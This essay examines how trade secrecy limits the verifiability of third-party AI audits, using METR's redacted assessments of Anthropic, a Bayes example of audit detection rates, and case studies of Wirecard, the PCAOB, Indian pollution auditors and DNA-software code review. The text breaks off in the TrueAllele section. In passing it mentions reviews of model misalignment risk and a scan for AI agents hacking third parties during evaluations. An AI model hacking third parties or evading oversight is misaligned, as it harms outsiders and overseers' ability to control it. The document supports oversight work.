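# Trade secrecy and verifiability in third-party audits of AI

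## What an audit has to prove, and what a trade secret protects

A third-party audit of AI is a check of a company's system, practices or claims by an outside body. Evaluators often call this a review or an assessment. Outsiders want such audits because the companies that build the most capable models keep much about them private, including how they trained the models and what their own tests found. An auditor can usually see that material only after promising not to publish it, so readers of the audit get a conclusion without all the evidence and have to decide how much to trust it.

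In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reported on how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. According to AP's (2026) summary of the findings, Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year before. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other AI developers move faster. Readers who doubt the conclusions therefore cannot fully check how METR reached them.

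### Trade secrets in law

Trade secret law broadly exists to protect material that could speed up a competitor. A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is not generally known and that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Protection requires no registration or publication, and it lasts only as long as the information stays secret.

The U.S. federal definition of a trade secret is in the U.S. Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021). Congress wrote it in 1996 and revised it in the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, which also gave owners a right to sue in federal court. Almost any business, scientific or technical information can qualify, in any form. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *Trade Secret—Defined*, splits the test into three parts: the information is actually secret, its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and it has independent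 economic value because it is secret. Since the 2016 revision, the information must not be generally known to other people who could profit from disclosing or using it, whereas the earlier test was whether "the public" knew it. A training technique that every rival laboratory already uses is therefore not a trade secret, even if nobody outside the industry has heard of it.

European countries long protected trade secrets unevenly. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) gave them their first common definition, according to *Trade Secret Protection in the European Union* (Dubey, 2026). Its three conditions are close to the American ones, and secrecy is judged among the people who normally deal with that kind of information. Under the preamble's broad reading of commercial value, information should count as valuable if, for example,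 its unlawful disclosure would probably damage the holder's technical potential, financial interests, strategic position or ability to compete. The definition excludes trivial information.

Neither system gives the holder a monopoly. A rival can lawfully discover the same thing independently or by reverse engineering. In Europe, anyone may also study and test a product on the market unless a valid legal duty prevents them. So an outsider who learns something about a chatbot by questioning the public version may be free to publish it, though a contract can limit that freedom.

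By contrast, an auditor whom the company lets inside under a confidentiality agreement has a duty to keep its trade secrets. Publishing one without the company's consent is unlawful under the European Union directive and, because of that duty, is misappropriation under the U.S. Code. The agreement also helps the company show later that it took reasonable measures to protect the secret. A company can thus share a trade secret with an auditor and still own it, but it loses the trade secret once the auditor publishes the same facts in a public report.

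Trade secret law sets the default when no other law applies, and legislatures can override it. The directive does not affect European or national rules that require companies to disclose information, including trade secrets, for reasons of public interest. Its preamble says that an auditor may lawfully acquire trade secrets during a statutory audit, which is one required by law, but remains bound by any legal duty of confidence. Courts must also dismiss a claim against a person who revealed misconduct or illegal activity to protect the general public interest. A company that cites trade secrecy against a voluntary audit is describing its rights under present law, which do not settle whether the public should be able to see the information.

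### What companies withhold, and why

AI companies guard four kinds of information most closely. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. Anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it, and can train it further to remove its safeguards. A competitor with enough hardware could use a company's training data and methods to build a similar model. Figures on how much compute (processing power) a company buys and how it divides that compute among projects would let rivals infer its plans. Internal results are less obviously valuable, but rivals could learn from a log of failed experiments what not to try.

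The loss would be quick and hard to reverse, since no court can make competitors forget a method. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that AI companies learn about each other's work mainly from what they publish, because sharing details privately with a competitor is socially and legally awkward. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, offers this as a reason to publish more, so that good safety practice can spread. A company with a lead in training methods can take it as a reason to publish less. Spreading safety practice and protecting a lead are compatible where safety evidence can be cleanly separated from information that would make a rival faster, but the two are hard to separate when the audit is about the speed of research itself.

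Companies often give several reasons for withholding evidence, and commercial value is only one of them. Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some safety-relevant information could be useful to malicious actors and that some is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". A working method for getting past a model's safeguards is a security concern, whether or not it has commercial value. Users' conversations are personal data, and exposing them would mainly harm the users.

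Contractual confidentiality is different from trade secrecy because a contract can cover information of any kind. Most audit agreements of this sort give the company a redaction right, the power to remove information from a report before publication. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could have redacted any part of their review or vetoed it. Anthropic made no redactions. In METR's November assessment, the right covered all non-public information, a far larger category than trade secrets. Such a clause would cover a record showing that staff skipped a safety test, even if the record had no value to a competitor.

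The reason for a redaction matters to readers because each reason calls for a different remedy. An auditor can often protect personal data by publishing totals instead of individual records. A security flaw may become safe to describe once engineers have fixed it. A commercial secret stays sensitive until rivals catch up. If only the contract prevents disclosure, the company can waive that restriction at any time. Readers can't tell which reason applies unless the auditor is allowed to say.

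Companies also have some reason to worry about an auditor's security, because sharing a secret with an auditor gives attackers another place to steal it from. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key that gave paid access to public models and ran up substantial charges on it. In May, others probed METR's systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses.

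### The confidential auditor

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), written after a workshop in April 2019, proposed letting trusted outsiders see what the public may not. Several of its 59 authors worked at OpenAI, itself a candidate for such inspection, including Elizabeth Barnes, who later founded METR. The paper accepted that developers have justifiable concerns about exposing commercial secrets, personal information and systems open to misuse, but objected that these concerns can become an incentive to evade scrutiny. Auditors with "privileged and secured access" could examine the private material and assess whether the developer's claims about safety, security, privacy and fairness were accurate.

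They acknowledged that nobody had yet established techniques for auditing AI systems and that it was unclear who would pay, and they doubted that one licensing scheme could suit so varied a field. They formally recommended only a task force to study how to conduct and fund such audits. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021), a shorter version published in *Science*, described what an auditor might give the public at the end. The auditor either testifies that a claim is true or releases the restricted data in anonymized or aggregated form. The paper added that audits build trust only if people trust the auditors and failing an audit has consequences, a condition that has proved hard to meet.

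The case for confidential auditors has changed little since then. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that openness alone is not enough to establish whether the most capable systems deserve trust, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and require expertise to interpret. They also say that current practice falls short, because developers typically grant access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and because developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

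An audit on these terms changes what it means to verify a claim. In 2020 Brundage and colleagues called a claim verifiable if it is falsifiable and if people can use evidence and argument to assess how likely it is to be true. This definition does not specify which people. A claim is publicly verifiable if any competent reader can check it from published material, and auditor-verifiable if someone with confidential access can check it while everyone else relies on that person's word.

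Relying on an auditor's word can mean trusting the auditor's honesty or trusting their judgment. Cotra thinks outside scientists will generally have to trust the auditor's honesty, but should have to trust their judgment as little as possible. She therefore asks evaluators for evidence transparency, which means publishing as much as possible of the evidence behind a conclusion so that readers can form their own view. Her main reason is that the field is immature. She thinks companies' statements about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague to confirm or refute cleanly, and no settled method exists for measuring that risk. A verdict on such a question is worth little without the evidence, even from an honest auditor. This concern is weaker for the arrangement that Brundage and colleagues favour when the claim is narrow and precise, because the expert then has less room for judgment.

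### What the auditor can reach, and what kind of claim it supports

Two terms from software testing describe an auditor's access to a model. With black-box access, auditors can only send inputs to the model and see its outputs, so they learn how it behaved on the inputs they tried. White-box access also lets them inspect the model's internals, such as its weights and its activations, the intermediate values it computes while producing an answer. They can use these internals to search for inputs that defeat the safeguards, or to look for signs of behaviour that ordinary questions do not bring out. Researchers have run experiments on how much difference the extra access makes.

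Actual audits don't fit the two labels well. For its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, an Anthropic model, METR (2026) had ten business days of access through an API, the interface by which programs query a model. It could also see the model's written reasoning, which made its access slightly more than black-box. But METR's own tests only supplemented its main evidence, and much of that evidence came from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. Information from the company can be richer than the results of a short series of tests, but the auditor has to trust the company for it, and the public has to trust the auditor.

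How much that matters depends on what the audit claims. The simplest claim is a measured result, such as a 70% score on a certain test. Anyone who has both the model and the test can rerun the test to check the result. If either is private, only the auditor can verify the result. Test makers have a good reason to keep questions private, because a model trained on them may score well without having the ability being tested.

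A measured result is useful to the public only if the model tested is the one people will use, so an audit also has to prove which model it tested. METR (2026) published its summary on Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, based on September 23 observations of a snapshot that it elsewhere called "Model 3 Early". The released version may differ very little from that snapshot, but readers can't compare the two. An auditor who works through an API can't check much better, since the company decides which model the API serves.

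Examining a model cannot establish how its developer behaved. Cotra notes that by September 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported slowing down reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, to improve safety. An auditor could not confirm this by questioning a model or inspecting its weights, because the evidence is in computing logs, internal messages and the memories of staff. This is why Brundage and colleagues, in their 2026 proposal, want auditors to see compute allocation and governance records and interview employees, as well as examine models.

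A judgment about risk draws on all of these and adds much interpretation. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models as of July 15 were low, and thought it plausible that the models had by then crossed the company's early warning threshold. They had read a private version of Anthropic's report and extensive other non-public data. Competent people could disagree about the same files, so a reader who sees only the verdict cannot tell how much of it came from the files and how much from the evaluators' prior views.

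Another kind of claim is that a problem is absent. For example, METR reported in its security post that, after an initial scan of its own evaluations, it had "no evidence of any agents hacking third parties". How reassuring this is depends entirely on how likely the scan was to find a hacking agent if there had been one.

### What a clean audit is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives that dependence a size. The numbers here are invented for illustration. Suppose that before the audit there is a 20% chance that a company's claim is false. Suppose too that true claims always pass, and that the auditor catches a false claim with probability *d*, the detection rate. After a clean audit, the chance that the claim is false all the same is

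P(false | pass) = 0.2 × (1 − *d*) / [0.2 × (1 − *d*) + 0.8]

Suppose that of 1,000 such claims, 800 are true and 200 are false. An auditor who catches 80% of the false ones lets 40 through, so 40 of the 840 claims that pass are false, or about 5%. An auditor who catches only 30% lets 140 through, so 140 of the 940 that pass are false, or about 15%. The chance that a claim is false was 20% before the audit. The first auditor reduces it by roughly three quarters, and the second by only a quarter.

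Both auditors would publish the same sentence, that they had found no problem. A reader who thinks either auditor equally likely to have done the work is left with a 10% chance that the claim is false. Secrecy does harm here partly because the redacted pages might have shown what the auditor examined, for how long and by what method, which an outsider could use to estimate *d*. Some of these facts have little commercial value. An auditor could report the number of days spent, the kind of access and the share of deliberately planted faults that the same method found. This would help readers a good deal without revealing anything about how the company trains its models.

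The company's control over publication also changes the calculation, and the effect depends on the form of control. If the company can veto any bad report from the auditor who catches 80% of false claims, the clean reports that are published are as reliable as before, but readers should worry about the audits they never hear of. If the company instead removes the finding from half of the bad reports, so that they read as clean, the effective detection rate drops to 40% and the chance that a passing claim is false rises to 13%.

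A veto over publication does similar damage if the company can hire another auditor. Suppose it quietly hires three such auditors, whose mistakes are independent, and publishes one clean report if it gets any. Nearly half of false claims get through, and the chance that a claim with a clean report is false is about 11%, more than twice what a reader would infer from the published report. Brundage and colleagues want standardized terms of engagement partly to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor.

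## Financial audits: trusting an opinion whose evidence is secret

Shareholders have long been in the same position as someone reading a redacted AI audit. A listed company publishes its accounts each year with an outside accounting firm's opinion, and the firm keeps the evidence for that opinion in its files. Companies routinely show sensitive records to their auditors under controlled terms, and Brundage and colleagues cite this as a precedent in their 2026 proposal for AI audits. But investors accept the auditor's opinion because of several other safeguards, which have sometimes failed.

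### What stands behind the signature

Accounting standards define what the company is claiming. Companies in most countries use International Financial Reporting Standards, and American companies use a separate national set. The standards specify, for example, which deposits a company may count as cash. "We held €1.9 billion in cash on December 31" is therefore a precise claim, and two accountants with the same documents should usually agree on whether it is true.

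Auditing standards set out how auditors test such claims. The auditor can see ledgers, contracts, invoices, board minutes and bank records, can question staff, and checks samples because checking every transaction would take too long. Under the standards, evidence normally carries more weight if it comes from outside the company, is an original rather than a copy, or reaches the auditor directly rather than through the company. To confirm a bank balance, the auditor writes to the bank and the bank replies directly to the auditor, so the company cannot alter the reply.

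The auditor records each test in working papers, in enough detail for another experienced accountant to follow the reasoning. These papers are confidential because they contain the client's contracts, prices and weaknesses, but a second partner in the firm reviews the most important ones before the firm signs the opinion, and regulators and courts can demand them later.

The public gets the accounts and a signed opinion in one of a few standard forms. An unqualified opinion means the auditor found the accounts fair in all material respects, with high but not absolute confidence. The auditor can also qualify the opinion, reject the accounts or decline to give an opinion. A reader can check that the figures add up and compare them with a competitor's. The reader cannot check that the money is in the bank, but the auditor can, which makes that claim auditor-verifiable.

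Because readers cannot check the auditor's work, the auditor must be held accountable in other ways. Governments license auditors and can take the licence away. Investors may be able to sue over a negligent audit, within limits that vary by country. In many countries a regulator also reads a sample of the working papers. An auditor who approves false accounts therefore risks a lawsuit or the loss of their licence, even if no shareholder sees those papers.

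### Wirecard's missing €1.9 billion

Wirecard was a payments company based near Munich and a member of the DAX 30, then the index of Germany's largest listed companies. EY, one of the "Big Four" accounting firms, gave Wirecard unqualified opinions for more than a decade, according to The Irish Times' *German audit watchdog bans EY over Wirecard work* (2023).

Most of Wirecard's reported operating profit came through subsidiaries that depended on three outside partners. Wirecard referred merchants to these partners, which processed the merchants' card payments and owed Wirecard the fees, less a commission. Little of this money reached Wirecard's own bank accounts. Wirecard said the partners paid most of it into escrow accounts, where a trustee held it as security against the partners' potential losses.

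The Financial Times questioned whether the business was real, and in October 2019 Wirecard's supervisory board hired KPMG, another of the Big Four, to investigate the years 2016 to 2018. KPMG's *Report Concerning the Independent Special Investigation* (2020) shows how the escrow balances got into the accounts. Each quarter the trustee confirmed only a total for each Wirecard subsidiary, with no individual payments, and Wirecard's bookkeepers adjusted the ledger to match. The trustee also confirmed balances to EY. KPMG found no discrepancy between those confirmations and the ledger, but this proved very little because both figures came from the trustee.

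The trustee was supposed to be keeping the money at a bank, which KPMG called Bank 1. Only Bank 1 could show whether the money existed and who had paid it in, although the trustee's letters looked like outside evidence because it was a third party. KPMG considered statements or confirmations from the bank "absolutely necessary" and never got them. The trustee had ended its dealings with Wirecard in the last quarter of 2019 and, KPMG heard, no longer answered requests. KPMG's account of the escrow money mentions no confirmation from Bank 1 to EY either. KPMG also received no evidence that Wirecard had assessed the trustee's reliability before appointing it.

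The evidence for payments of about €1 billion was therefore the trustee's own statements. KPMG could trace only €85 million, which partners had paid into accounts at Wirecard's own banking subsidiary.

A second trustee then took over, and KPMG was told that the balances had moved to two other banks. It received electronic copies of statements in the new trustee's name, none of which mentioned Wirecard. On March 4, 2020, an employee at a branch of one bank told KPMG that the bank was holding the money for Wirecard. Written confirmations followed later that month, but the banks had apparently addressed them to EY, and KPMG saw only scans. KPMG wanted replies directly from the departments that handled such inquiries, but the pandemic delayed them past KPMG's deadline. In June the two banks, both in the Philippines, said that the documents were fake.

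KPMG concluded that it could not confirm whether or not the partner revenues existed. To protect personal information and business secrets, it moved the details into annexes and replaced the names of partners, trustees and banks with labels. It could still publish the problems with the evidence without giving away a trade secret. A careful reader of the main report could learn the most important fact, that nobody had produced a bank statement for the €1 billion. KPMG also described documents that arrived months late, interviews that Wirecard kept postponing and copies that it could not authenticate. On April 23, 2020, KPMG received minutes of the 2016 and 2017 meetings with partners from EY, although Wirecard had said that no formal minutes existed for those years.

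Wirecard (2020) announced on April 28 that KPMG's investigation had found no incriminating evidence of false accounting. Wirecard's *Key aspects of the KPMG report on the independent special review* (2020), published on May 3, went further. It described the partner revenues as verified to the standard of an annual audit, and listed the trustees' confirmations among the documents that KPMG had received. KPMG's report showed that the April announcement gave little evidence that the accounts were sound. Without bank statements, transaction data or customer contracts, the investigators had almost no chance of proving that revenue was invented.

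On June 22 Wirecard announced that €1.9 billion it had claimed to hold in escrow was missing, according to ESMA, the European Union's securities regulator. The company became insolvent the same month.

The German audit regulator, APAS, took almost three years to act against EY. In 2023 it found that the firm had breached its professional duties in the audits for 2016 to 2018. It fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from new audits of companies of "public interest", which include listed companies, according to Accounting Today's *EY Germany handed two-year ban after audit failures*. EY could keep its existing clients, The Independent reported. Five current and former EY auditors faced fines of €23,000 to €300,000, according to Compliance Chief 360's *EY Germany Fined Over Wirecard Audits*. APAS did not decide whether EY had acted with intent or negligence. EY's loss of clients, including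 Commerzbank and the asset manager DWS, may have hurt it more than the fine.

Investors are still trying to recover money from EY. In October 2026 Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) ruled their test case against EY inadmissible, as *BGH beendet Musterverfahren gegen EY im Fall Wirecard* (2026) reported. The court held that claims against an auditor fall outside the old law on investors' test cases, according to *Wirecard* (Schebitz, 2026). The investors' lawyers now want to resume individual suits that courts had suspended. The Munich court trying the suspected fraud plans to give its verdict on January 14, 2027, according to *WDH/Wirecard* (2026), a news agency report. Liability is supposed to make auditors careful, but it is a weak deterrent when it takes more than six years to take effect.

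### Enron and the inspector that followed

American auditing had its own crisis two decades earlier. Enron, an energy trading company in Houston, went bankrupt in December 2001 after using outside partnerships to hide debts and inflate profits. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. In 2000 Andersen earned about $25 million from Enron for auditing and another $27 million for other services, so it risked losing more than the audit fee if it disputed the accounts.

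Confidential working papers are a safeguard only if they still exist when someone entitled to read them asks for them. As regulators began to investigate, Andersen's staff destroyed large numbers of Enron documents. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002, and it soon stopped auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm.

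Before Enron, American accounting firms largely reviewed one another. In the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, Congress gave that job to a new nonprofit body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises. The PCAOB registers firms that audit public companies, inspects their work and can punish them. The Act also restricted the other services a firm may sell to a company it audits.

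### What the inspectors publish

PCAOB inspectors select some of a firm's audits, read the working papers and judge whether the auditor had enough evidence to sign the opinion. They inspect firms with at least 100 listed clients every year and firms with fewer at least every three years. The inspection is a second confidential check, and the public sees only part of the result.

Part I of an inspection report is public. It describes faults in particular audits but does not name the clients, so a shareholder cannot tell whether the faulty audit was of their own company. Part II covers weaknesses in the firm's system of quality control. As the PCAOB (2026) explains in its report on KPMG, the law bars it from publishing these criticisms unless the firm fails to address them to the board's satisfaction within 12 months. A firm can therefore keep its weaknesses private by fixing them in time.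 In March 2026, for example, the PCAOB (2026) released further portions of an earlier report because the firm had missed the deadline for dealing with certain problems.

The latest results for the six largest firms came out on August 13, 2026. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give the share of inspected audits in which the auditor lacked enough evidence for the opinion:

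| Firm | 2023 inspections | 2024 inspections | 2025 inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

The combined rate for the first four firms, the Big Four, fell from 20% to 8% in a year. These rates do not describe all audits, because inspectors mainly choose the ones they consider risky. A deficiency means that the firm gave an opinion without doing enough to support it. The accounts may still be correct, as the PCAOB (2026) cautions in its report on Deloitte. Across firms of all sizes, the rate was 39% in the 2024 inspections, according to the PCAOB. *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (Bloomberg Tax, 2026) reports that inspectors found faults in 66% of the brokerage audits they examined in 2025.

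George Kramer, a lawyer at the PCAOB for 12 years, doubts that the Big Four improved so quickly. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), he puts the odds that chance produced their combined fall at 1 in 14,000. He calculates that the 2025 rate would have been 14% to 17% if earlier trends had continued. He suspects that firms persuaded the board or the SEC to delete findings. The law gives a firm 30 days to contest a draft report, and the firm can then ask the SEC to review the final version before the public sees it.

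There are other explanations. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. Kramer's odds make luck unlikely, but inspectors could also have chosen less troubled audits. He has no direct evidence of deletions and admits he is speculating. Outsiders cannot settle the matter because the law keeps the inspection process, including the firms' objections, confidential and might prevent the PCAOB and the SEC from publishing even an innocent explanation. Audit committees, the board members who oversee a company's auditor, can ask the firm what changed between the draft and the final report, but ordinary shareholders have to trust the inspector much as they trust the auditor.

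The inspector is also under political pressure. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate removed that provision. The SEC has replaced all but one of the board's members, cut its budget and required it to reduce its staff. In August 2026 the PCAOB was planning to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). It still disciplines auditors, and in November it revoked the registration of 97 firms, its largest mass revocation (O'Bannon, 2026, *PCAOB Strips 97 Audit Firms of Registration*). It also reorganized its enforcement division into five units (Bramwell, 2026, *PCAOB Creates Five Units Within Enforcement Division*).

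### An experiment with pollution auditors

After the post-Enron reforms, companies still chose and paid their own auditors. Three former SEC chairmen had supported making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a more radical change in Gujarat, an industrial state in India.

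Since 1996 a court order had required highly polluting plants there to submit yearly audits of their emissions. A plant normally hired an auditor, who measured its pollution three times a year and reported to the state regulator. Control plants in the experiment paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit. A proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, which suggests that auditors were skipping measurements.

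The experiment covered 473 plants over two years, and roughly half of them received a new system. Under the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, and the most accurate half received 52,500. The other plants kept the old system, and the researchers re-checked a sample of their audits for comparison.

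Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for airborne particles, and most readings fell just below it. The re-checks found that 59% of plants exceeded the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance. The new system cut such false reports by about 80%. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once and reported more accurately under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from better firms joining the scheme.

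Comparing the audits with the re-checks implies that the detection rate, the share of violations that auditors reported, was at most 35% under the old system and up to 86% under the new one. About a third of "compliant" readings were false under the old system, compared with roughly 8% under the new one.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants under the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at control plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within legal limits barely rose. A few control plants with extreme pollution enlarge the average effect. When the researchers cap the highest readings, the effect falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

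The researchers introduced random assignment, central pay and re-checks together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The accuracy bonus came later, and reported pollution at the treated plants jumped when it began. This suggests the bonus had its own effect, though something else could have changed at the same time.

Of these measures, re-checks come closest to replacing disclosure. Random assignment and central pay remove reasons to lie, but they give outsiders no evidence that an auditor told the truth. Re-checks provide that evidence by repeating the auditor's measurements and comparing the results, as a sceptical reader might do with the full data. A regulator could publish how often re-checks confirmed each auditor's readings without revealing any plant's figures.

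Re-checks would probably not work well alone. Duflo and colleagues argue that if plants still chose their auditors, those with a reputation for leniency would win business. Someone also has to act on the reports. In Gujarat the regulator could cut off a plant's electricity, so a truthful report mattered to the plant whether or not the public read it.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

AI audits are as confidential as financial audits but have few of the supports that help people trust a financial audit. The most basic gap is in standards. An unqualified opinion on a company's accounts has a fixed meaning, but two evaluators who call a model's risk "low" may mean different things and may have used different methods. Brundage and colleagues describe standards for how companies should work with outside assessors as being at an early stage. Measured results are an exception, because a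 score on a fixed test is about as narrow a claim as a bank balance.

Independent confirmation is harder to carry over from financial audits to AI audits. Company accounts largely record dealings with other people, who keep records of their own. If Wirecard had money in a bank, for example, the bank would have a record of it. Often nobody outside an AI company has a record of its most sensitive facts, because the company trains the model, runs the internal tests and writes the logs itself. A cloud provider could confirm how much computing power it rented to the company, but probably not which experiments the company ran on it. An evaluator who tests the model directly gets first-hand evidence, as an accountant does by counting stock in a warehouse, provided that the company has supplied the right model.

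The Wirecard case suggests asking who created each piece of evidence and whether it reached the auditor without passing through the company. Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels, which similarly grade an audit partly by how little it relies on the company's statements. An evaluator could publish the answers to these questions for each main conclusion, as KPMG in effect did, even if the evidence had to stay private.

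AI auditors also face less outside pressure. No established body accredits them or routinely inspects their files. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, with government-approved standards and the power to revoke accreditation. The PCAOB's recent history is a reason to make such a body publish more about its own work, since outsiders can't easily detect political pressure on a secretive inspector. It is largely untested whether someone who relied on a careless AI audit could successfully sue the auditor. Brundage and colleagues want the law to protect good-faith auditing without leaving a gap in which nobody is liable.

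AI companies also have more control over what the public reads than listed companies do. A listed company can replace its auditor, but it cannot delete paragraphs from the auditor's opinion, and the law requires it to publish audited accounts. Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed the review by Jurkovic and colleagues. AI audits could adopt a compromise modelled on Part II of a PCAOB report. An AI company could keep a safety problem confidential for a set period, and the auditor could publish the finding if the company had not fixed the problem by then. This would suit security flaws better than training methods.

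Re-checks may be the easiest support to copy. A second team with the same access could repeat a random sample of an evaluator's tests and publish how often the results agreed, without revealing the questions or anything about the model's training. This would work best for measured results, because a second measurement can show that the first was wrong. If two teams read the same confidential files and agree that a catastrophe is unlikely, readers learn that the first team's judgment was not unusual, but both teams could still be wrong.

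## Forensic software: source code reviewed under court seal

A criminal court can order a company to show its trade secrets to an expert working for the other side. American courts have done this with programs that analyse DNA evidence, usually under a protective order that limits who may see the material and what they may say about it. The expert then becomes a confidential auditor whom the company did not choose, whereas evaluators who audit AI companies by agreement cannot compel disclosure.

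### What DNA software calculates

A DNA profile lists the genetic variants, called alleles, that a person carries at a set of locations, or loci. If a sample comes from one person, an analyst can compare it directly with a suspect's profile. A swab from a gun may hold traces of several people. Their alleles overlap, some fail to show up, and stray fragments of DNA add others. Probabilistic genotyping software models these errors and reports a likelihood ratio:

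LR = P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)

E is the DNA evidence. H₁ is the hypothesis that the suspect contributed to the sample, and H₂ is the hypothesis that an unrelated person did instead. A ratio above 1 supports H₁, and a ratio below 1 supports H₂.

A laboratory cannot look up the correct likelihood ratio, which depends on modelling choices inside the program. In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the New Jersey Appellate Division contrasted this with a breathalyser, whose reading a laboratory can check against a blood test. Published papers may describe the modelling choices, but programmers can implement a sound method wrongly. A defendant who doubts the ratio therefore has reason to ask for the source code.

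### New York's Forensic Statistical Tool

New York City's crime laboratory, part of the Office of Chief Medical Examiner, developed the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST) and used it in about 1,350 cases from 2011. The laboratory refused to give defence lawyers the source code, saying the code was proprietary. It also refused to let outside experts examine a working copy of the program, according to *The Right To Confront Your Accusers* (Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues, 2019).

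Valerie Caproni, a federal judge in New York, was the first judge to order the laboratory to hand over the source code for FST, its DNA software. She did so in a gun possession case against Kevin Johnson, in which FST had given a likelihood ratio of 156 for one gun and 66 million for another. Caproni ruled in July 2016 that the code was relevant, as ABA Journal's *Federal judge releases DNA software source code* reported. Her protective order barred lawyers and experts from sharing or discussing the code. Nathaniel Adams, a computer scientist at a forensic consulting firm in Ohio, reviewed it for the defence.

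Adams found that FST could discard evidence without notifying the user. One function added up the frequencies of the alleles observed at a locus. If the total reached 97% in any of four reference populations, the program left that locus out of the calculation. Most people's alleles would be among those observed at such a locus, so a match there means little. But a suspect with a rare allele that was missing from the sample would lose evidence in his favour.

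The laboratory had changed FST after state regulators approved it. Soon after starting casework in 2011, staff found a mathematical problem that could skew results, took the program offline and recoded parts of it. Matthews and colleagues say these changes included the data-dropping function. The laboratory ran a "performance check" but did not repeat the full validation study or tell the state commission. One of its technical leaders later said the change had not affected the program's methodology and so needed no approval.

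The public could read only a redacted version of Adams's affidavit. It included his view that the correctness of FST's behaviour "should be seriously questioned", but other defendants could not see all his reasons. In September 2017 ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, asked Caproni to lift the protective order. She did so in October, and ProPublica put the code online, as it reported in *Federal Judge Unseals New York Crime Lab's Software for Analyzing DNA Evidence*.

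The laboratory did not oppose the unsealing, but it continued to defend FST and dismissed Adams's criticisms as cosmetic. Its general counsel told Caproni that the redactions in the experts' affidavits had worsened misunderstandings of the code. Because of the secrecy, outsiders could not judge the criticisms the laboratory was answering.

Once the code was public, outsiders could measure the function's effect. Matthews and colleagues ran FST with the function on and off, using 439 mixtures that the laboratory had made for its own validation study. The function dropped data from 104 of them, or 24%. They then compared 40 of the affected mixtures with 700 people who had not contributed to them, for a total of 28,000 comparisons. With the function on, five results changed to false inclusions, which wrongly pointed towards a person, and about as many changed the other way.

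The researchers, who include Adams and staff of two public defender organisations, conclude that the function skewed results towards including innocent people. They call the number affected modest and found no sign that the laboratory meant to disadvantage defendants. Their counts support the conclusion only weakly. FST produced 23 false inclusions with the function on and 23 with it off, though nine had ratios above 10 with it on, compared with five with it off. With the function on, FST also wrongly excluded three real contributors it had included with it off, so the function could help a guilty defendant.

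In *State's Brief and Appendix in Support of Motion for Reconsideration*, a prosecutor's filing in the *Pickett* case, Elson writes that New York's DNA Subcommittee found no merit in complaints about the laboratory's science and that the inspector general declined to investigate. In 2020, a federal appeals court upheld the use of FST evidence, but Mark Dwyer, a state judge, had excluded it from four cases by October 2017. The laboratory had replaced FST at the start of 2017, which its director attributed to changing FBI standards.

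The code review showed that the laboratory had made an undisclosed change, which a competent reader can now confirm. Finding out how many of the 1,350 cases came out wrong would still require rerunning the evidence from those cases.

### TrueAllele and the terms of inspection

Corey Pickett faced a murder charge after a shooting in Jersey City in 2017. Some DNA samples were unsuitable for traditional analysis, so prosecutors sent the data to Cybergenetics, a company in Pittsburgh. Its program, TrueAllele, identified Pickett as a source of DNA on a revolver and a ski mask. His lawyers asked for the source code and hired Adams to examine it.

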